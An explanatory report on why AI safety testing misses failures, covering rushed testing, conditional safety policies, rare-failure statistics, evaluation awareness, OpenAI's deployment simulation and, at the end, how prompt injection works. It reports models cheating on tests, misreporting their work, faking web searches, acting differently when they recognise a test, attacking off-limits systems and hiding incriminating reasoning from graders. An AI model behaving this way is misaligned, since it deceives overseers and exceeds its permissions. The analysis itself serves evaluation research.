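These articles rely largely on anonymous sources, but OpenAI's replies support the claim that testing became shorter. OpenAI disputes that it became worse. The role of rivals is less certain. Windows Central and City AM both attribute the hurry to competition from companies such as Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. The person who had worked on o3 gave a slightly different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Demand could hurry a company even without rivals, because it would lose revenue by making eager customers wait.

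### Why shorter testing is not always worse

In the formula from the previous section, the harm left after testing depends only on the testing rate k times the number of weeks T. A company that cuts testing from 26 weeks to one must therefore remove harm 26 times as fast to get the same result.

Automation could plausibly speed up testing for some faults. A company that needs a million answers to a fixed set of prompts can collect them on many computers at once. It is harder to speed up the work of an expert who has to learn how a model behaves, think of an attack, see it fail and try another. Testers needed two months with GPT-4, which suggests that some problems take time to find, although testers with better tools might have found them sooner.

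New models may also need less testing than GPT-4 did. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month as the Financial Times report, that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If a new version differs little from the last one, some of the earlier evidence still applies. OpenAI said it had built automated tests to match this faster pace and would keep using experts for "deep dives". It can also start testing before a model is finished, which saves time at the end, but a late change could alter behaviour that testers have already checked.

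Anthropic's experience suggests that a tight schedule can make testing worse even if no rival imposes it. The company used to require a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In October 2024 it relaxed this to every six months, or sooner if the computing behind a model had increased enough. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), teams on the three-month schedule had to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods.

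The length of testing is therefore weak evidence without knowing what the tests found. It would help to know how many serious faults testers found in each model before launch, and how many were discovered only afterwards.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' published safety policies are more direct evidence that rivals affect safety decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and most such measures remain voluntary. At least two leading companies have made some of their promises conditional on what other companies do.

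OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, says it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The fuller wording reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", with the stated aim of avoiding a race to the bottom.

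The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but it has some logic. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm while still inconveniencing its users. The last condition also stops two companies that both follow the rule from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because only the one with stronger safeguards would be allowed to weaken them. A third company with no such rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

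Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

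Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the race argument. The company said that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed weak regulation. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as part of a wider call to slow down.

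Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Those cases include having a careless rival close behind, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution.

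According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken promise. The new policy did add some obligations, including regular public risk reports and, for the most capable models, review by outside experts. Both companies' clauses deal with catastrophes, so they provide little evidence about how competition affects testing for everyday problems such as flattery or bad medical advice.

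### Have companies kept their commitments?

In its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, graded seven companies on their plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic received the highest grade, a D, and five companies received an F (results reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie, 2025). These grades do not show whether competition led companies to cut safety testing. They measure preparation for future systems and do not count late or missing system cards (a developer's published reports on how it tested a model). A company can also fail because it never had a good plan, rather than because competition led it to abandon one.

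Some companies have also done more than competition alone would suggest. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help with biological weapons accepted a burden before anyone had proved the danger. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method, by January 1, 2027, for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on October 6, 2026, with an automated system. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance, so outsiders would have noticed if it had missed them.

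## Why does testing before release miss failures?

Even a company under no pressure from rivals could test a chatbot for months without seeing a certain kind of failure, then release it and have users run into that failure thousands of times a day. This is partly because users have far more conversations with the chatbot than testers do.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, and a company tests m conversations chosen independently and at random from real use. Each has a 1 − p chance of being free of the failure, so the chance that all m are free of it is (1 − p)^m. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean result to 5%:

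(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to 1.2 billion conversations a week, which assumes only one conversation per weekly ChatGPT user.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
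| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 36,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,200 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But a company with 10,000 clean tests can't rule out 360,000 failures a week, and it needs about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in a million. Test sets usually contain only hundreds or thousands of prompts, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

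Asking the same prompts repeatedly helps with only part of the problem. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single response to it shows a given bad behaviour. They found that many prompts have a small elicitation probability, including some that the model nearly always refuses. If the probability is 1%, a tester who asks once will probably miss the failure, while one who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it.

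Repeating the same test prompts doesn't cover new subjects. Suppose a chatbot always gives the wrong dose for one drug, and one conversation in 100,000 concerns that drug. A random set of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including a prompt about it. Running each prompt 100 times doesn't change that chance.

### How tests differ from real use

The rule of three also assumes that test prompts resemble what users will ask, and companies often choose prompts that don't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers mostly use handwritten, synthetic or deliberately difficult prompts. This is reasonable, because testers who want to study rare cases have to seek them out. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a user in danger, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about one.

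OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built around real conversations that the company's existing models had handled poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The test can show whether a new model handles known problems better, but not how often users will encounter them.

Testing before release may also miss problems that nobody has seen before. GPT-5.1, for example, used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a new behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. A tester who had never heard of this behaviour would have had little reason to test for it.

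Even a representative set of prompts goes out of date, because new tools, world events and the school calendar affect what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when OpenAI replaced it. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions. People may also give a more capable model kinds of work that nobody gave the old one, so past conversations can't fully represent its future use.

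Agents are harder still to test realistically, because a task can take hundreds of steps. If each step independently carries a one in 10,000 chance of an unsafe action, an agent has about a 5% chance of acting unsafely at least once in 500 steps, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so in a ten-step test.

The agent's actions also depend on files, websites and accounts that change as it works. Testers may be unable to recreate all of them, but letting an unreleased agent use the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, told the Science Media Centre that tests of single agents cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave.

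### When the grader is wrong

A person or, more often, another language model must decide whether each answer counts as a failure. If this grader misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate from the rule of three doubles. Ten thousand tests with no detected failures could then be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.06%, or 720,000 failures a week.

False alarms also make real failures harder to find. Suppose that 100 of a million answers contain a real failure, and that a grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 0.1% of the good answers. It will flag 90 real failures and about 1,000 good answers, so people must read about 1,090 answers to find the 90 failures.

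Models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answers. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model's measured ability therefore depended heavily on which attempts METR identified as cheating and how it scored them.

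Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher describes skimming some of the model's work that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader look faulty, but a closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

### Models that recognise a test

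Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records of both. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones. The results depended partly on the wording of the questions, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

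Many tests are easy to spot. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

Developers now report in their system cards whether models show awareness of being tested. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published results from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for deception and sabotage. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the first setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it believed the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

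*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic documented, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express. Its investigators examine the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and another model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appeared to influence a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed Mythos's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

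Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use, though a model might be expected to behave better when it suspects a test. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may take more liberties if it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

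Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the test measured changed them substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

In a small experiment by peralice, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one task from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line gives some indication of what the test measures, which may explain why it had more effect than simply telling the model it was in a test. The researcher called the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

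Other evidence points to smaller effects. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that what reasoning models say about being in a test has little effect on what they do. Some tests are therefore still useful despite evaluation awareness, but a company can't assume that real behaviour will be a little worse than its test results, because the error could go either way.

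### Checking that a fix worked

The weights that produce a language model's bad medical answer also help produce its recipes and computer programs. A developer who retrains the model to correct that answer therefore can't trace what else the change will affect, unlike a programmer repairing conventional software, who can trace which parts of the program use the changed code.

Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users less and invented fewer facts than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it was too discouraging or moralising slightly more often. GPT-6 Astra was less deceptive than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulations but searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

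Changes can also interact, as OpenAI suspected after the GPT-4o update. Ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so a company can't thoroughly test them all. It can test the combination it plans to release, but if that version misbehaves, tests of each change on its own may not show which changes are responsible.

When failures are rare, it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If the old model failed in one conversation in 10,000, the company must test the new one about 30,000 times without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. With fewer tests, it could mistake luck for a successful fix. Small experiments can mislead researchers in the same way. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), a coding agent did 25% worse on one task after researchers changed what they told it about the purpose and review of its code. In a larger version of the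 experiment, the gap shrank and became statistically inconclusive.

A fix may also work on one test and fail on a similar one. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they attacked nearby systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had not trained Astra specifically for this test, so the result was a promising sign that the improvement extended to new situations.

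The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra different hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). All the attacks took place in a simulation, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in one, so these rates may not apply to real systems. But the same model's attack rate was zero in another set of exercises, so the rate varied with both the exercises and the wording of the instructions.

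Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not solve the underlying issue. Such training can still help. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in an agent designed for long tasks, and reported that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. A company can get stronger evidence that the issue is solved by keeping some tests out of training and writing new ones after training, as OpenAI did for some of its tests of Astra.

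### Rare failures and serious ones

One objection is that most failures are trivial. If a chatbot gets a film's release date wrong 1,200 times a week, a company would be foolish to run three million tests to prevent it.

Most failures seem to be minor. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 internal coding tasks and graded any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. It flagged 13.62% of tasks at levels 1 or 2, which cover problems such as overstated confidence. Only 34 tasks (0.063%) reached level 3, which covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. OpenAI found none at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan.

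But the rare failures can still cause most of the harm. At invented costs of $1 for each of the roughly 7,400 minor failures and $5,000 for each of the 34 serious ones, the minor failures would cost $7,400 in total and the serious ones $170,000. A single misbehaviour rate that combines both kinds can therefore be misleading. A new model could halve the overall rate by overstating its confidence less often, while deleting users' data twice as often.

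The worst failures are also the hardest to rule out. Even if OpenAI's simulation had matched real use perfectly and its grader had made no mistakes, finding no level 4 failures in 54,218 tasks would not rule out a rate of about one in 18,000. A thousand random tests can measure a 13% failure rate to within about two percentage points, but they would probably contain no more than one or two failures as rare as level 3 ones.

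Companies have good reason to test for severe harm with difficult, unrepresentative cases, even though these can't show how often the harm will occur. If an agent deletes a customer's only backup in such a test, the company learns of a possible failure that 10,000 ordinary conversations might never have revealed.

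## How well can companies forecast failures before release?

A company can use a limited test to predict how its chatbot will behave in far more conversations than the company could try itself. A method published by Anthropic researchers predicts how dangerous the riskiest prompt will be as people send more prompts, and one published by OpenAI researchers predicts how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

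### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts once each and the model refuses every time. The riskiest of those prompts might work one time in 10,000 or one time in a billion, and the test can't tell the two apart. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single reply shows the bad behaviour, and convert it into a score:

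score = −ln(−ln p)

Riskier prompts have higher scores. For many kinds of data, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

score(n) = A + B·ln n

Jones and colleagues find A and B by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release. The straight line is an assumption, because extreme values can also follow other patterns.

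An invented example with 1,000 test prompts shows how the extrapolation works. One prompt in 1,000 is at least as risky as the riskiest prompt, and one in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth riskiest. Suppose the fitted line puts these two levels at probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01%. Their scores are −1.93 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.29 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Extending the line gives the last three rows of the table.

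| Number of prompts | Score of the riskiest | Chance that it works once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | −1.07 | 5.4% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably see nothing wrong. But the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would work about one time in 50, and an attacker who found it and sent it 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

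Jones and colleagues tested the method on two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base versions Anthropic had made them from. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model trained not to refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers then used the tested model's token probabilities to calculate the chance that it would reply with one particular harmful sentence, so they didn't have to generate thousands of replies.

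The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to estimate the probability of failure on the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

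The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured in powers of ten, though most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was under two percentage points. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

Testing for one exact sentence misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times and counted the replies that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce that information more than half the time. This method is more realistic but needs at least a million replies.

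The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking would take millions or billions of prompts. They also assume that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send after release, which doesn't hold when an attacker learns from each refusal and rewrites the prompt.

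### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, tests a new model on messages people sent to an earlier one, so OpenAI doesn't have to guess what people will ask. Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after removing identifying information. They delete everything after each chosen message and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

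An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking. The researchers add any they find to their list and freeze the instructions for the model that grades each kind. The forecast is the share of replies the grader flags. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real GPT-5.4 conversations, so the researchers can't make a forecast look better by changing the definition of misbehaviour. However, if the grader makes mistakes, the forecast and the measured rate could agree and both be wrong.

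The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were responses that OpenAI's rules prohibit, such as producing sexual content or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

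The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results for GPT-5.4 use the April predictions, which came too late to inform the launch.

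### What the simulation predicted well

Companies deciding whether to launch a new model benefit from knowing whether a behavior will be more or less common than in the old one. OpenAI usually tests for this with difficult prompts that earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the difficult prompts.

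Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed the prompts on that topic, so they predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven, a much smaller advantage. Still, a test that every model passes is useless for predicting changes, and a company can fix this only by finding harder prompts.

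Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as predicting either 15 or about 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the true number was 10. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
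|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. A company that had this forecast before launch could retrain the model or at least warn users.

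### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

Many rates barely changed between the two models, so assuming no change was often nearly right, while the simulation introduced errors. The simulation did better than that assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine that changed less. Before launch, a company doesn't know which group a behaviour will fall into. The 92% figure has the same weakness because it covers only cases that turned out to involve a large change. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 (74%), and the difficult prompts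 did so in 16 (59%).

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, the sham web searches that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it more than tripled. Encouragement of emotional dependence was also forecast to fall slightly, but it rose by a factor of about 2.5.

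To find the cause of such errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference had to come from the simulation. Inaccurate simulation caused most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the simulation didn't generate replies with the same software that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging, but the accuracy of a forecast made before release still depends on the simulation used at the time.

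The statistical evidence for the method is also weaker than the headline results suggest. The predictions registered before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly more accurate than either the previous model's rates or estimates based on difficult prompts. The later predictions did beat the difficult-prompt estimates, but after seeing the real rates, the team found and fixed a mistake that had made those estimates look worse. This correction left the simulation's advantage only just significant, and Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

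The conversations in the study came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so they did not represent all users. The researchers also left out ChatGPT's temporary chats, its version for large businesses, the coding agent Codex, requests from other companies' applications and any conversation with an attached file. A behaviour that mostly occurs when a model reads an uploaded contract, for example, could therefore be common without showing up in the study.

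Rare behaviours are also hard to forecast, because even a large audit can miss them. The automated audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. For a sample of that size, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of an unseen behaviour at about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues set a more cautious threshold of about 0.003%, because they assumed that the audit might miss a new behaviour with fewer than ten examples and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. A behaviour just below that threshold could still occur nearly 30,000 times in every billion replies. The only evidence that the audit can find a new behaviour is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, and that behaviour was fairly common.

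OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours it already tracks if they occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Future versions could include a higher share of risky conversations and correct for this afterwards. For example, if 1% of conversations accounted for nearly all the failures, a company could simulate only those and divide the resulting rate by 100. This would find about 100 times as many failures for the same effort, but it would miss any that occurred in conversations nobody thought were risky.

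Finally, the simulation covers only one reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, so the simulation can't show how a conversation would develop if a new model flattered the user a little more in every reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. It may matter more for agents, and OpenAI has argued that tests of long-running agents should be about as long as the tasks they will do in real use.

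### How often models recognise a simulation

Models seldom recognise replayed conversations as tests, which is a clear advantage over most other tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations, but it correctly identified nearly all traditional tests. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

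The researchers also used another model to check how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned tests unprompted. Explicit reasoning that someone was testing the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in two groups of traditional alignment tests. Metagaming, which covers any reasoning about how the model is being graded or monitored, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in between 0.84% and 76% of samples from the different groups of traditional tests.

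On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. This makes it less likely that a model will behave unusually well or badly just because it has detected the test. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper pointed out that models also become suspicious in real use when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it. A company that removed such errors and file changes from its simulation would therefore make it less realistic.

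### Simulating an agent's tools

An unreleased agent needs tools to do its tasks but can't safely use live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools. When the agent tries to read a file or run a command, the simulator makes up the response. Without further help for the simulator, a judging model shown a real and a simulated version of the same task identified the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original task, a record of that task, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to information on the network. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

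That result comes from about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, for which the company had kept a complete copy of the code. Realism has also varied since. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a newer judge model chose the simulated version 42% of the time. The record of the original task is also less useful when the new agent takes a different approach from the old one, which is when a company would most want to predict its behavior. To test an agent that books travel or manages email this way, a company would need an equally good copy of the user's accounts.

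*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes similar difficulties at the bank Nubank, which tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before customers use them. Nubank can run 100 of these conversations in under ten minutes, and they have exposed agents that failed to use their tools correctly. But any tool that could change an account is replaced by artificial responses, so the simulation can't show whether the bank's real systems would respond too slowly or whether an action would have unexpected side effects. Nubank still relies on results from real customers to decide what to deploy.

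### Forecasts in later launches

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation, although it has not always been able to check its forecasts. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to estimate how often the new model would produce prohibited content. By the time it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare those estimates fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. A company can be held to account for a forecast only if it keeps its method stable long enough to check the result, but it also has to improve the method to avoid errors like the one for calculator hacking.

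OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, would produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected prohibited sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected Sol to misrepresent its work as complete about 30% less often. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many behaviours at once. If 20 behaviours had not changed, this rule would still flag about two of them.

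When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. The simulation therefore resembled real use fairly closely, but this doesn't show whether the forecasts for Sol were right, because people may use a new model differently.

The best later evidence comes from OpenAI's internal use of Sol. A simulation of employees' coding tasks predicted that Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission or getting around security controls. When OpenAI monitored how employees actually used Sol, it saw increases of similar size. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the absolute rates were low and advising users to supervise long coding tasks.

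The forecast for GPT-6 Astra was better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in simulated coding tasks. But it also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's graders rely on that reasoning to detect deception, so some of the improvement could be due to misbehaviour going undetected. Astra also stayed within its instructions more reliably than Sol in OpenAI's other tests, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

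### Who can use deployment simulation

To test an unreleased model on past conversations, a company needs a large supply of recent ones, users' permission to analyse them and enough computing power to generate new responses. Building the system takes engineering work, but the company can then check for many behaviours without writing a new set of prompts for each, so careful testing takes less staff time.

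Companies that already run a popular chatbot therefore have an advantage. A start-up preparing its first product has no conversations to replay. Even OpenAI has few useful ones when it launches a new kind of product, because chatbot conversations don't show how people would use an agent that can spend their money. A company in either position could start with a small trial release and replay the conversations from it before expanding.

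Outsiders who lack access to private conversations can make forecasts from public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to publication. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each respond to 100,000 of these chats. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also correct about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

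Outside testers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error of WildChat forecasts for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. A regulator or researcher could therefore get a rough idea of which failures are common in a new chatbot without the developer's private data. They could not check the forecasts against real use, because only the developer has those conversations. WildChat may also work better for OpenAI's models than for other companies' models, because its conversations came from users of OpenAI's models. It contains little that would help test an agent.

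## Why can AI applications not simply be patched against attackers?

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model fails in ordinary use, but an attacker searches for an input that makes it fail. When someone finds such an input for conventional software, the company usually patches the flaw. Nobody has found a comparable patch for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI application reads.

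### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

When an agent summarises a user's email, the software joins the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails into one text and gives it to the model. Every part of that text can affect what the model writes next, so a sentence in a stranger's email can steer the agent much as the company's instructions do. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to favour the company's and the user's words, but the model learns this only as a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

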